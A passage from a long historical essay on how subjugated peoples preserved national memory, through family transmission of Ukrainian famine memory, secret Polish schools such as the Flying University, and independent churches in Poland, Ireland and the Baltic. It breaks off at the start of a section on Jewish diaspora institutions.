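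A district without partisan bases was not necessarily hostile to partisans. The two protest results also depend heavily on the weather method, since a simple comparison without it gives effects close to zero (0.07 and 0.05). The voting results are more convincing because both methods give effects in the same direction, and the sign reverses between the Stalinist elections and the free ones.

This makes outward loyalty a poor guide to what families are passing on. In 1933 a man visiting his native village was outraged that people had so quickly "forgotten" and "forgiven" what the authorities had done. An observer judging by votes in 1950 would have agreed with him. The memory reappeared in politics when it became safer to act on, and by then many of the people acting on it were too young to have seen the famine. If the threat had stayed credible, nobody could have told from the villagers'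 behaviour whether they remembered.

Families account for only part of this. Rozenas and Zhukov also used 1,246 interviews from 2017 in three eastern provinces, where pro-Russian separatists had recently held some of the towns. In places the separatists had never held, people who said that relatives had died in the famine were more opposed to pro-Russian armed groups, by 0.38 on a five-point scale. The difference disappeared where separatists had ruled for 90 days. Only about 20% of respondents reported a famine death in the family, but people in the worst-hit districts held more anti-Russian views whether or not their own relatives had died. Rozenas and Zhukov take this as a sign that neighbours, friends and co-workers also passed on the story. Soviet control of schools and newspapers had not stopped all transmission outside the family, because neighbours had lived through the famine too.

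That 20% also shows how much memory a family can lose. If each respondent had ten relatives in Ukraine in 1932, and one person in ten died at random, about 65% of respondents would have had a death in the family. The real share must have been lower, since deaths clustered in particular households and villages, but 20% still looks too low. Some of the other respondents probably lost relatives but never heard about it from their grandparents. The survey counts them as unaffected, so it partly compares families who talked with families who did not. The district results avoid this problem because they include a district's famine deaths and votes whether or not anyone remembers them.

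### Living memory and its limit

The Egyptologist Jan Assmann, in *Communicative and Cultural Memory*, distinguishes two kinds of group memory. Communicative memory is passed on in everyday talk. It has no specialists, ceremonies or fixed texts, and people acquire it as they acquire speech. It normally reaches back about 80 years, the span of three generations who can talk to one another. In *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity*, Assmann allows 100 years at most. Cultural memory consists of texts, rituals, feasts and monuments, and it can last indefinitely, but only if institutions keep it in use rather than just in storage. Priests, teachers or scholars have to explain an old text to people whose lives no longer resemble those of its writers.

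Assmann takes an example from the anthropologist Jan Vansina, who studied how African societies without writing describe their past. People knew a great deal about the last three generations and about the origin of their people, which specialists taught through songs and rites. For the time in between, they knew a name or two, or nothing. This gap moves forward with each generation, so people eventually remember little or nothing of what nobody has put into a song or rite.

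The lie about Katyn lasted fifty years, and when it ended many of the victims' children were still alive to correct it. They formed an association called the Katyń Families. Sariusz-Skąpska's *The Katyń Families* describes the association's members as mostly elderly last witnesses. The new republic built monuments and planted oaks for individual victims. If the censorship had lasted until 2040, great-grandchildren would have had to correct the lie using some letters and a gravestone.

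The partition of Poland outlasted living memory of the old Commonwealth, which by Assmann's count ran out around 1875, more than forty years before independence. Later generations had their own risings of 1830 and 1863 to talk about at home, and some veterans of 1863 lived to see the new republic. They could tell their grandchildren what it was like to fight the Russians, but the grandchildren needed books and someone to teach them to learn about the Commonwealth's laws, parliament and borders.

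## Secret schools and state schools

Under Russian rule, most Polish children never had an official teacher, and those who did were unlikely to learn about the old Commonwealth's laws from one. Poles set up secret schools to fill both gaps, from reading lessons in workers' flats to a university that had no building.

### What the rulers wanted from school

After the rising of 1863–64, the Russian government wanted to keep Polish nobles and Catholic priests out of elementary schools. It put village meetings in charge of the schools, lent money for buildings and at first let children learn in their own language. The number of schools in the Kingdom of Poland nearly tripled in a decade. Miąso (1990), in *Tajne nauczanie w Królestwie Polskim w świetle dokumentów władz rosyjskich* ("Secret teaching in the Kingdom of Poland in the light of Russian official documents"), describes how the state then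 cut its grants and stopped letting peasants choose the teachers. From 1885 teachers had to use Russian for everything except religion and Polish, and Polish was taught for two hours a week.

Older students had lost Polish-language teaching earlier. Russia turned Warsaw's Polish university into a Russian one in 1869, and Bartnicka dates the complete Russification of secondary schools to 1872. Polish history, geography and literature disappeared from the curriculum.

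Russia did not pay for enough schools to make this policy work. In 1904 the Kingdom had 1.7 million children aged 8 to 14, and only about 306,000, or 18%, attended an official elementary school. Prussia's schools, by contrast, were compulsory and reached nearly every Polish child. In the 1870s Prussia made German the language of instruction in its Polish provinces, at first with an exception for religion, and in 1887 it dropped Polish as a subject from elementary schools.

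### Secret lessons in reading

Russian officials refused to let peasants have someone without formal qualifications teach a few children. Retired teachers, church organists, priests and often other peasants taught them anyway. Officials discovered 320 secret schools in three provinces between 1870 and 1904, probably a small share of the total. Patriotism was only one motive. According to an 1893 report from Łomża province, peasants liked these schools because they were cheap and closer than the government's.

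The fine for secret teaching was 22.50 roubles, or two and a half months' pay for an elementary teacher. The policeman or guard who found the school received five roubles of it. When the finance ministry stopped these rewards in the early 1880s, discoveries fell sharply. Local police could evidently find secret schools, but had little reason to look without the money. In 1900 the tsar raised the penalty to 300 roubles or three months' arrest, extending to the Kingdom a rule in force in Russia's western provinces since 1892.

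Those provinces included most of Lithuania, where villagers hired travelling teachers called *daraktoriai* to teach small groups of children in farmhouses, usually in winter. The teachers often used Lithuanian prayer books, which were also illegal. In the 1897 Russian census, literacy in the largely Lithuanian province of Kaunas was well above the empire's average, although few children there went to state schools.

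In Warsaw, a secret society led by Cecylia Śniegocka taught about 20,000 children from 1894. The police never uncovered it, though it took few precautions. Teaching on legal premises could be riskier. In 1891 inspectors found that a charity's nurseries were teaching children over seven to read and write, and the authorities removed 1,500 children.

### The Flying University

Women could not attend the university in Warsaw, and girls' schools taught less than boys' schools did. From 1882, groups of women met in private flats to hear lectures. Around 1885 a teacher, Jadwiga Szczawińska, merged these groups into one institution with a common programme. It became known as the Flying University because its lectures moved from flat to flat. Students arrived alone or in pairs to avoid notice, according to Angulo's *The Flying University*. *The Clandestine Educational and Self-Education Movement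 in Warsaw* (Święćkowska, 2024) explains that elected representatives of each group arranged times and places with the lecturers.

The programme for 1893 survives because the police got hold of a copy. It had departments of social sciences, history and philology, and mathematics and natural sciences. Most courses met for one or two hours a week for a year or two, and the whole programme took five or six years. Polish history and literature were the most popular subjects. Chemistry students worked in the laboratories of a museum and a paint factory. Mineralogy classes met inside the Russian university, where a Polish scholar looked after the collection. Miąso thinks the humanities courses could have been at university level, but mathematics, taught by a lawyer, was probably closer to popular science.

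Most of the lecturers were scholars who could not get posts at the Russian university, and for many of them student fees were their main income. Students paid two roubles to enrol and two to four roubles a month for each subject. Two subjects cost almost as much as an elementary teacher earned, so most students came from educated or landowning families. Reduced fees were available, but Miąso suspects they were rare.

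Szczawińska also co-founded a library, which was licensed as a commercial reading room. Scholars lent it their books, and in 1907 its 3,000 titles became the core of Warsaw's first public library. In 1889 she proposed research places for women who had already completed their studies. Others, who wanted to use the opportunities for new students, called her a despot and set up a rival "republican" university.

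Police files that Miąso read show that the police knew about the Flying University by 1893, although Angulo writes that it ran for twenty years without getting caught. In March of that year they intercepted a letter that described the courses, and by October they had the programme and a list of lecturers with their addresses. The programme gave fees in Austrian guilders to suggest that the courses were in Kraków, but the gendarmes were not deceived. In January 1894 they arrested Szczawińska and her husband, the editor Jan Władysław Dawid. The interrogators deliberately asked them nothing about the university, and the couple were released after a week.

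The authorities let the case drop later that year. They lacked evidence for a trial, and the gendarmes had described the university as not hostile to the state. They also never told the governor-general, who was ill, what they had found. Bartnicka adds that the organisers bribed the local police, though Ludwik Krzywicki, who taught there for years, denied it. The university hid individual lectures better than it hid its own existence, and it survived largely because the officials who knew about it did not close it.

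Close surveillance would have taken a lot of work. In 1899 police agents followed more than a dozen Warsaw educators from early morning until they went home. The agents' diaries fill volumes of about 1,000 pages each. According to Miąso, they record only whom the educators met and how often.

### How many students?

Popular accounts often say that 5,000 people attended the Flying University, usually citing Brian Porter's *When Nationalism Began to Hate* (2000), a history written a century later. No register exists to confirm the number. According to Urbańska's *Wyższe kursy dla kobiet* ("Higher courses for women"), the organisers kept no statistics for fear of reprisals.

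The other estimates vary widely. Urbańska cites about 100 students around 1890, about 300 in 1893 and several hundred in 1905. The police estimated 180 to 200 in 1893. Bartnicka writes that the number grew from about 200 a year at the start to about 1,000 at the end of the century, by which time men also attended. Święćkowska reports estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 women over the whole period.

These figures may differ partly because students stayed for different lengths of time. An average of 300 students over twenty years would mean 1,200 people if each stayed five years, or 5,000 if each stayed a little over a year. If the average was 600, which is closer to Bartnicka's account, 5,000 people would have stayed about two and a half years each. Students could take a single subject, so 5,000 is possible, but 1,000 to 2,000 women is the safer estimate.

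Even the higher figure is smaller than the about 6,500 Poles who studied at Warsaw's Russian university between 1870 and 1900. The Flying University's influence came more from its students' later work than from its size. Most taught in girls' schools or private homes, or worked in underground popular education, so what they learned could reach many children who never heard of the university.

Legal status made a large difference. In 1906 the Flying University became the Society of Science Courses, which taught about 25,000 students by 1920, 70% of them women. The Russian authorities had to approve its lecturers, but it no longer had to hold its classes in private flats.

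### Schools with a hidden timetable

Some legal schools also taught in secret. Jędrychowska (2019), in *The Roads to Independence of the Female Students of Private Schools*, describes two private girls' schools in Warsaw that followed an official programme and a hidden one. At the school of Jadwiga Kowalczykówna and Jadwiga Jawurkówna, a bell warned of a Russian inspector so that pupils could swap their maps for handicrafts and teachers without a permit could hide. Jadwiga Sikorska's school taught Polish history, literature and geography before or after official hours, often calling these lessons handicrafts. The headmistress kept the record of them locked in her desk.

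This arrangement gave pupils a qualification as well as a Polish education, but it depended on every child keeping quiet. Jędrychowska finds no mention of any pupil at the first school breaking the secret, but her evidence comes largely from former pupils' memoirs and histories of the schools, which are unlikely to name a pupil who talked. According to Miąso, bribes also protected many illegal girls' schools.

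### Strikes in Russian and Prussian Poland

In 1905, with revolution spreading through the Russian Empire, Polish pupils and students went on strike for schools in their own language. By October the government had allowed private schools to teach in Polish, except in Russian language, history and geography. Catholics had made up about 61% of students at Warsaw's Russian university at the turn of the century, and the boycott reduced their share to 5%. Certificates from the new Polish schools did not entitle pupils to enter a university in the empire. From 1908 the authorities took back some of the concessions.

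Polish children in Prussia went on strike over religion lessons, the last subject many of them had in Polish. In 1901 teachers in the town of Września beat pupils who refused to answer in German, and a court jailed some of the adults who had protested. In a much larger strike in 1906–07, tens of thousands of children went to school but refused to pray or answer in German during religion lessons. The strike ended without a concession after the authorities had fined parents, kept strikers in school past the normal leaving age and expelled their older brothers from secondary schools.

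Prussia had more control over its schools than Russia did, and in 1906 it had no revolution to deal with. The Prussian strike failed to change the law, but it made tens of thousands of families choose a side in public. The Russian strike won schools mainly because the government was already in trouble.

### Universities in Galicia

Poles could also study in their own language in Austrian Galicia, where the authorities had allowed Polish in most schools and at the universities of Kraków and Lwów since the 1860s and 1870s. The number of secondary pupils there grew from under 5,000 in 1860 to about 35,000 in 1908. By 1914 Lwów's university had more than 5,500 students and Kraków's about 3,000, several times as many as the Flying University ever taught at once.

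Galicia also trained people from the other parts of Poland. Of the 585 assistants who worked at Kraków's Jagiellonian University between 1891 and 1929, 164 came from the Kingdom. In 1920, two years after independence, Poland had ten institutions of higher education. Secret courses could not have supplied their laboratories or given young scholars the years of paid research they needed to become professors. A single ruler of all Polish territory could have closed the route through Galicia, but the territory was divided among three powers.

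### Secret teaching under German occupation

Germany's policy after 1939 was much harsher than any tsarist policy. In the occupied territory around Warsaw and Kraków, the Germans closed universities and general secondary schools but left elementary and vocational schools open. In May 1940 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wrote that Polish children should learn to count to 500, write their names and obey Germans. He added that he did not think reading was necessary. Teachers caught giving secret lessons could be sent to a concentration camp or killed.

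Teachers set up a secret organisation in the autumn of 1939, and professors resumed their courses in private flats. The Flying University's legal successor, by then called the Free Polish University, went underground too. By the usual estimates, secret secondary classes had about 100,000 pupils in 1944, and secret university courses had up to 10,000 students. These figures are less certain than ordinary school statistics because nobody could safely keep full records. In elementary schools, teachers added lessons in Polish history and geography, which the Germans had banned.

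Poland had trained these teachers and professors during twenty years of independence, so the secret schools of 1939 did not have to build up a staff as those of the 1880s had. The later schools also had a government-in-exile and an underground state that could support them and recognise their certificates. But secret teaching was much weaker in western Poland, which Germany had annexed and from which it expelled many educated Poles.

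### The Flying University of the 1970s

Communist Poland had free schools and universities that taught in Polish, so dissidents could concentrate on teaching what the censors had removed, such as the history of Polish–Soviet relations. In 1977 they revived the Flying University's name for lectures in private flats. *Uniwersytet Latający 1977-1978* (2000) connects these lectures with earlier discussion groups. One group met at the home of the writer Jan Józef Lipski, where speakers included the poet Antoni Słonimski and the historian Władysław Bartoszewski.

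Audiences ranged from about ten to 150 people, and the university held 120 lectures in its first year. In January 1978 its organisers also adopted the old name Society of Science Courses. Unlike the women of the 1880s, they announced their lectures, which made them easier for both students and police to find. Police and hired gangs broke up meetings, and attackers threw the dissident Jacek Kuroń down the stairs of his own building. In Kraków, Cardinal Karol Wojtyła, the future Pope John Paul II, lent the lecturers church halls, which the police were more reluctant to enter. The lectures ended with martial law in December 1981.

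### The people secret schools missed

Most Polish children under Russian rule probably had neither an official school nor an organised secret one. Śniegocka's Warsaw lessons reached 20,000 children, but 1.4 million were outside official schools in 1904. Many children learned to read from a parent or neighbour, and many others never learned. In the Polish census of 1921, about a third of people aged ten or over could not read and write. Secret teaching was strongest where educated people lived close together, and it reached few of the children whose parents could neither teach them nor pay someone to.

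### Does the first schooling decide?

The political scientist Keith Darden argues that a population takes its lasting national identity from the schools that first make it literate. Parents who cannot read have no written history to set against the teacher's, so the first generation to go to school accepts the history taught there. Those pupils later pass it on to their own children and use it to judge what later schools teach. A new government that changes the textbooks therefore faces parents who already have a national story.

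Darden compares neighbouring parts of what is now western Ukraine. People in Galicia learned to read in Austrian schools that taught in Ukrainian, and they later fought hard against Soviet rule. Across the mountains in Transcarpathia, where Hungarian schools had taught no Ukrainian national story, resistance was much weaker. In *The Great Divide* (2006), Darden and Anna Grzymala-Busse found that communist parties were more likely to lose power after 1989 in countries where more people had become literate before communism.

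Russian Poland broadly fits this argument. Educated Poles had a national literature long before 1885, and Russian-language schools then reached too few peasant children to give uneducated Poles a different identity. Most Estonians and Latvians could read before Russia imposed its language on their schools in the 1880s, and Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians all had their own national schools between the world wars. In France, by contrast, state schools were often the first to teach villagers to read and write, and they successfully spread French.

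Prussia is a harder test of Darden's argument. Many Poles around Poznań had gone to Polish-language elementary schools before the 1870s, and they stayed Polish under the German schools that followed. The Masurians of southern East Prussia also spoke a form of Polish, but learned loyalty to Prussia at school. In a 1920 plebiscite covering their region, more than 97% of voters chose East Prussia over Poland. Darden's argument predicts this difference, but so does religion, because the Masurians were Protestants. Poland was also losing a war against Soviet Russia at the time, which made joining it risky.

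Ireland fits the pattern worst. From 1831, state-funded schools taught mass literacy in English and largely left out Irish history, yet the pupils' descendants founded an Irish state. The state schools were not always the first, because unofficial hedge schools had already taught many people to read, but the hedge schools often taught in English too. The Irish evidence suggests that churches, newspapers and politics can supply a national story that the first schools leave out.

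The order of schooling therefore matters, but it does not determine the outcome. If Darden is even partly right, the secret reading lessons mattered more to Polish identity than the lectures of the Flying University, whose students mostly knew they were Polish when they enrolled. A ruler would also do best to teach children before anyone else could, which is one reason a later section discusses Chinese preschools in Tibet.

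### Ukrainian lessons under Russian occupation

Some children in Russian-occupied Ukraine now combine official and secret schooling in much the same way. They attend local schools that follow the Russian curriculum and secretly study at Ukrainian schools online, often in the evening. Ukraine had moved much of its teaching online during the pandemic and the first months of the full-scale invasion, so many schools could keep teaching pupils whose towns Russia had occupied. In 2024 Ukrainian officials put the number of these online pupils in the tens of thousands, out of several hundred thousand school-age children under occupation.

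Online lessons solve some of the problems that limited the Flying University. The teacher can work safely outside the occupied area, the class does not need a flat to meet in, and pupils can earn a recognised Ukrainian certificate without paying fees. But the family takes on most of the risk. Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that the occupation authorities had threatened parents with fines, detention and the loss of custody if their children followed the Ukrainian curriculum. Soldiers searching phones at checkpoints may find a school app or a message from a teacher. A child studying alone also lacks the company that students in Warsaw had when they learned forbidden history together.

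Most of the parents went to Ukrainian schools themselves, so if Darden is right, Russian lessons will have trouble changing what their families believe. His argument is less useful for predicting what happens if the occupation lasts until today's pupils have children of their own. A child who was five in February 2022 is now nine or ten and, if her town fell that spring, has never sat in a Ukrainian classroom. She can join one online only if an adult at home takes the risk.

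## Churches the state did not control

A Polish or Irish child who never attended a secret school usually still belonged to a parish. The priest had a reason to gather people every week, and he knew most families by name.

The churches most useful to a subjugated people chose and paid their own clergy and answered to a superior whom the government could not arrest. Their members met weekly, heard sermons in their own language and kept feast days that the government had not chosen. It also helped if the rulers belonged to another religion, because even a small child could then tell the two peoples apart by how they worshipped. Few churches had all these advantages.

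### Bismarck and the Polish peasants

Early in the nineteenth century Prussia began to turn its Polish serfs into landowners. Polish leaders had hoped to recruit peasants for a rising by promising them land, and Hagen (1972) argues that the reform took that chance away from the Polish nobility. A peasant near Poznań in 1870 owed his farm to the Prussian state and had little reason to miss a Commonwealth that had kept his family in serfdom.

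Then the government attacked his church. Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the newly united Germany, wanted to bring the Catholic Church under state control and weaken the Catholic party in parliament. This campaign, the Kulturkampf ("struggle over culture"), also affected German Catholics. Matusik's *The Grand Duchy of Poznań* describes a law that let the state punish clergy for hostile sermons. The May Laws of 1873 then put the training of priests under state supervision and gave officials the final say on who got a parish. In 1875 Prussia stopped its subsidies to clergy who would not promise to obey.

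Mieczysław Ledóchowski, the archbishop of Gniezno and Poznań, was an unlikely national hero. A history on the Greater Poland Uprising website calls him a loyalist and says his conflict with the government made him a martyr supported by the peasant masses. Prussia imprisoned him in February 1874 and expelled him two years later. Priests then ran his archdioceses in secret, and many of them went to prison too. According to the Catholic magazine Omnes, the authorities imprisoned or expelled more than 1,800 priests across Prussia, and by the end of the 1870s a quarter of parishes had no priest.

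During the Kulturkampf, German-speaking officials locked up priests, so a villager who had never thought about Polish statehood might find nobody to bury his mother. His anger did not necessarily make him want a Polish state, and few peasants left a record of what they wanted. But the arrests gave peasants a grievance in common with the nobles and the clergy, and the children who went on strike in 1906 were defending prayers in Polish.

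Priests also led much of the economic competition with the Germans. Two of them, Augustyn Szamarzewski and then Piotr Wawrzyniak, headed a union of Polish cooperatives. From 1886 a state commission bought estates, especially Polish ones, for German settlers, with subsidies of almost 800 million marks by the end of 1912. By 1914 Poles had nevertheless bought over 100,000 hectares more than the commission, according to Matusik. Even the German scholar Ludwig Bernhard, who wanted more German settlement, concluded in 1907 that the clergy were crucial to running the Polish organisations.

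### The Penal Laws and the Irish clergy

The Penal Laws might have ended the Catholic priesthood in Ireland within a lifetime. In 1697 the Irish parliament ordered bishops and members of religious orders to leave. It let about 1,000 parish priests stay if they registered, but without bishops nobody could ordain their successors.

Irish colleges in Catholic Europe kept training priests, and bishops quietly returned to Ireland. The Dublin Review of Books' *Gaelic and Catholic?* (2015) describes this outside support as probably the most important practical difference between the religion and the Irish language in those years. Catholic governments could put diplomatic pressure on Britain, but there was no Irish-speaking state abroad to do the same for the language. Until 1766 the popes let the exiled Stuarts, who claimed the British throne, nominate Ireland's bishops.

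Britain tried a gentler approach in the 1790s. Catholics got the vote in 1793, though they still could not sit in parliament. From 1795 the state funded a seminary at Maynooth to replace the colleges that the French Revolution had closed, and the seminary's first president hoped it would save Ireland from revolution. The clergy strongly opposed the decade's radicals and lost support as a result. In 1806 a priest in County Cork complained that people had largely lost confidence in their clergy.

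British supporters of Catholic rights then proposed letting Catholics sit in parliament if the king could veto the appointment of their bishops. Reid (2026), in *Reform, Religion, and Radicalism*, finds that most of the Catholic movement was willing to accept this, and papal letters advised some form of state oversight. The lawyer Daniel O'Connell led the opposition. Ireland had already lost its parliament, and he saw the Church as its last national institution. His side rejected both the king's veto and the pope's advice. The Irish Church stayed outside British control partly because Irish Catholics would not follow Rome on politics.

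### Priests and O'Connell's voters

O'Connell's Catholic Association, founded in 1823, asked its supporters for a penny a month. It needed collectors all over the country, and Hoppen (1999) says in *Riding a Tiger* that the scheme brought in most of the priesthood almost by accident. Priests also spread political arguments. According to Reid, Sunday Masses included writings by James Doyle, a bishop who argued for Catholic equality under the British constitution.

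Elections were the hardest test of the priests' influence. Many Catholic voters were small tenants who voted in public, so a landlord could evict those who defied him. In 1826 the Association, with priests as organisers and fundraisers, defeated the landlords' candidate in Waterford. In 1828 O'Connell himself stood in County Clare, although a Catholic could not take a seat in Parliament (Barron, *The Clare Election of 1828*). He won by 2,057 votes to 982 (Gash, *The County Clare Election, 1828*, 1973).

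A local story suggests how much persuasion this took. In the National Folklore Collection's *An Incident from the Clare Election July 1828*, a landlord called Arthur threatens to evict any tenant who goes to vote. Father Bourke of Broadford visits each of them, and only three promise to go. Schoolchildren collected the story in the 1930s, so the details may be wrong, but a legend that exaggerated the power of priests would have had more tenants agree.

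The government gave way in 1829 and admitted Catholics to parliament without gaining a veto over their bishops. It also raised the property qualification for voting, which by Reid's figures cut the Irish electorate from 300,000 to 37,000. Most of the small tenants whose votes had won the elections could no longer vote. The bishops tried to withdraw their priests from politics after 1829 and failed.

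Weekly Mass probably mattered less to these campaigns than one might expect. Only about a third of Catholics attended before the Famine of the 1840s, compared with more than 90% by the end of the century, according to the Dublin Review of Books. O'Connell's priests therefore had to reach many people at home or at outdoor meetings. The number of priests also grew after the Famine, from about 2,500 in 1851 to 3,700 in 1901, Ó Corráin reports in *Catholicism in Ireland, 1880–2016*, while the island's population fell by about a third.

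### A national church that worked in English

The Irish Church grew stronger as the Irish language declined, and it did little to stop the decline. Perhaps 40% of the population still spoke Irish in O'Connell's time. O'Connell spoke it too but said he did not regret its gradual abandonment, and Hoppen finds that this hardly hurt his popularity among Irish speakers.

Most Welsh speakers belonged to Protestant chapels outside the established Church, and the chapels stressed Welsh in services and reading to distinguish themselves from it. Clerics also produced many of the Welsh periodicals. Irish Catholics already differed from the established Church in religion, which may be why their clergy felt less need of a separate language. Mass was in Latin, so a parish could change the language of its sermons without changing the rest of the service.

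By the late nineteenth century, "Catholic" and "Irish" meant almost the same thing to three quarters of the population, according to Ó Corráin. The Church helped sustain the claim to self-rule mainly by following its members' political views. In 1916, 22 of the 31 bishops and auxiliary bishops said nothing about the Easter Rising. Two years later, when most nationalists opposed conscription, the bishops declared that conscription was against the will of the Irish nation. Ó Corráin argues that they had little choice in politics, because opposing the laity would have alienated it.

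### Communist Poland and the Great Novena

Under communist rule, more than 90% of Poland's population was Catholic, a larger share than before the war because of the murder of Poland's Jews, the new borders and the expulsion of Germans. In February 1953 the government claimed control over Church appointments. The bishops refused to accept this, and in September the police arrested their leader, Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński. The state held him without trial for three years in a series of monasteries and convents.

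The state released Wyszyński in October 1956, when a new party leader, Władysław Gomułka, needed his help to calm the country after workers' protests. Wyszyński encouraged Catholics to vote in the next election. In return the Church recovered much of its freedom, though the state could still object to appointments.

While still in detention, Wyszyński had begun to plan the Great Novena, a national programme of prayer that lasted nine years, from 1957 to 1966, rather than a novena's usual nine days. It led up to the thousandth anniversary of the baptism of Duke Mieszko I, which conventionally marks the beginning of Polish history. Priests throughout the country preached on each year's theme, such as the family or the young. A copy of the Black Madonna, the icon at the monastery of Jasna Góra in Częstochowa, travelled from parish to parish.

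The novena took national history to villages that had no museum or uncensored library. It also competed with the party's celebration of the same anniversary as a thousand years of Polish statehood. The party refused to let Pope Paul VI attend the religious celebration. In 1966 the police seized the travelling icon and confined it to Jasna Góra. Parishes continued the processions with the empty frame, and anyone who asked why it was empty learned that the police had taken the icon. Parishes also had their own classrooms, because they had taken over religion lessons when the state removed them from schools in 1961.

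### The papal visit of 1979

In October 1978 the cardinals elected Karol Wojtyła pope. As archbishop of Kraków, he had lent his church halls to underground lecturers. The Polish Church now answered to a Pole abroad, and the government did not dare refuse him a visit. He visited Poland as John Paul II from 2 to 10 June 1979.

Estimates of the crowds are rough because nobody could count them properly. A common figure for the Mass in Warsaw's Victory Square is 300,000, with many more people in the surrounding streets. Estimates for the last Mass in Kraków range from around one million to more than two million. Totals for the whole visit range from several million to more than ten million, in a country of 35 million, though the larger totals probably include people who went more than once. State television mostly avoided showing the crowds.

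People who had kept their opinions to themselves could now see how many others had come. Church volunteers kept order, which showed that Poles could organise a huge event without the party. Fourteen months later, strikers founded the independent trade union Solidarity, which grew to nearly ten million members. They had other reasons to strike, including higher meat prices, and dissidents had been organising among workers since 1976. The visit probably made Solidarity larger and more confident, but there is no good way to measure by how much.

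### Catholic Lithuania and the Lutheran Baltic

The Soviet authorities treated Lithuania's Church far more harshly than Poland's communists treated theirs. They shot one bishop in 1946 and imprisoned others, and by 1947 only one bishop remained in office. They left one seminary open and limited its intake. Lithuanians kept putting up crosses on a hill near Šiauliai after the authorities bulldozed it in 1961. In 1972 about 17,000 people signed a petition for religious freedom, and the underground *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania* began to record the persecution. In 1979 nearly 150,000 people, more than 4% of the republic's population, signed a petition for the return of a confiscated church in Klaipėda.

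The Lutheran churches of Estonia and Latvia started from a weaker position. Their pastors had preached in Estonian and Latvian for centuries, but under the tsars most pastors were Germans. German-speaking nobles often chose them, so peasants could see them as the landlords' men. In the 1840s about 100,000 peasants joined the tsar's Orthodox Church, many hoping to get land.

Many pastors left with the Baltic Germans in 1939–41 or fled west in 1944, and the heads of both churches ended the war abroad. Their successors at home needed Soviet approval. The authorities also promoted secular coming-of-age ceremonies, and Lutheran confirmations fell steeply. Some Latvian pastors started a movement for religious freedom in 1987 and later supported independence, but the Lutheran churches never became as central to resistance as the Catholic Church in Lithuania.

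| Church | Who chose the clergy | Who paid them | Superior abroad | Language of preaching | Rulers' religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic, Prussian Poland, 1870s | The Church, until the state claimed the final say | Parishioners, with state subsidies | Pope | Polish | Mostly Protestant |
| Catholic, Ireland, 1820s | The Church | Parishioners | Pope | Irish and, increasingly, English | Protestant |
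| Catholic, Poland, 1956–89 | The Church, subject to state objections | Mostly parishioners | Pope | Polish | Official atheism |
| Catholic, Soviet Lithuania | The Church, under heavy state restrictions | Parishioners | Pope | Lithuanian | Official atheism |
| Lutheran, Soviet Estonia and Latvia | The churches, with state approval | Parishioners | None with authority over them | Estonian or Latvian | Official atheism |

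Under Soviet rule, the clearest difference between the Catholic and Lutheran churches of the Baltic was that the Catholics had a superior abroad. The Soviet authorities could remove a Lithuanian bishop but could not make the pope appoint the man they wanted. The Lutherans had nobody outside the country who could refuse the state's candidates. Lutheran congregations also had weaker ties to their clergy to begin with, so the pope's role cannot fully explain why the Catholic Church was harder to control.

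### When churches served the ruler or shut people out

A church leader abroad has his own interests. In June 1832, after Russia had crushed the Polish rising, Pope Gregory XVI told Poland's bishops that Catholics owed obedience to the tsar. Gregory also ruled the Papal States, where people had recently revolted, and he wanted monarchs to support one another. Polish priests nevertheless helped the rising of 1863, and Russia exiled the archbishop of Warsaw for twenty years.

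Governments also recruited clergy. Poland's communists sponsored a movement of "patriot priests" in the 1950s, and their secret police cultivated informers in the Church until communist rule ended. In January 2007 Stanisław Wielgus resigned as archbishop of Warsaw just after taking office, when documents showed he had agreed to work with the secret police. A priest who informed could do unusual damage because people trusted him with their secrets. The Church could survive some informers because the police still could not dictate every sermon.

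A national religion also leaves out anyone who does not share it. If a Pole is by definition a Catholic, a Polish Jew or Protestant can never fully belong. O'Connell often spoke of an inclusive Irish nation, but in 1833 he called certain Protestants "foreigners to us, since they are of a different religion". *O'Connell and Liberal Nationalism* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026) argues that he did not want a Catholic state. Hoppen agrees that O'Connell's liberalism was largely genuine, but cites his private remark in 1842 that a Catholic majority in an Irish parliament would go a long way towards funding the Catholic Church. Ulster Protestants had reason to worry about such a parliament, and their opposition led to partition. Catholics had made up 73% of the island's population, but after partition they made up 93% of the Free State's and 34% of Northern Ireland's.

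### Necessary, helpful or incidental

Estonia shows that a people can regain its state without a strong church. In its 2000 census, fewer than a third of adults said they followed any religion. Estonians had kept their language, their memory of the republic and their claim to self-rule by other means, including the song festivals that a later section describes. Lithuania declared independence first, in March 1990, and its Church may be one reason. Another may be that Lithuanians made up about 80% of their republic's population, against 62% for Estonians and 52% for Latvians, so they had fewer Soviet-era settlers to win over.

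A church alone was not enough either. Catholics in the German Rhineland also lived under Protestant Prussia and went through the same Kulturkampf. As Hoppen notes, they had no way to stay nationally distinct from their rulers, and they remained Germans.

Religion did make a difference where people already had a separate language. In 1920 the Protestant Masurians voted almost unanimously for East Prussia. A year later, about 40% of voters in Upper Silesia, where most Polish speakers were Catholic, chose Poland. Prussia had held Upper Silesia since the 1740s, and the region had left the Polish kingdom four centuries before that. Its voters also had economic reasons, and Poland was in less danger than in 1920, but the gap between the two votes is too large to treat religion as incidental.

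An independent church therefore helped but was not necessary. It was most valuable where governments had closed or taken over every other institution, because rulers could easily shut a school or newspaper but found it much harder to abolish a religion that most of the population practised. Jewish communities had no pope or bishops and relied on a body of law that any trained scholar could carry to another country.

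## Text, law and ritual in the Jewish diaspora

Before the year 70, Jewish public worship centred on the Temple in Jerusalem, where priests offered sacrifices every morning and afternoon and pilgrims came for the main festivals. After the Romans destroyed the Temple, Jews had to practise their religion without an altar, and most of them had to do so outside their own country. Over the next few centuries they developed a form of worship that needed only some scrolls, ten men and someone who knew the law.

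### From the Temple to the synagogue

The Sadducees, the group closest to the Temple, soon disappeared. The Pharisees, who wanted ordinary Jews to study and keep the law, had schools that could move. The rabbis were scholars who gradually became Judaism's religious authorities, and *Rabbinic and Other Judaisms from 70 to 250* (2014) traces their institutions to the oldest of these schools. In *The Hebrew Bible in Ancient Jewish Education*, Hezser (2023) cautions that historians no longer see the rabbis simply as the Pharisees' successors. At first the rabbis were a small group, and other Jews could choose whether to consult them.

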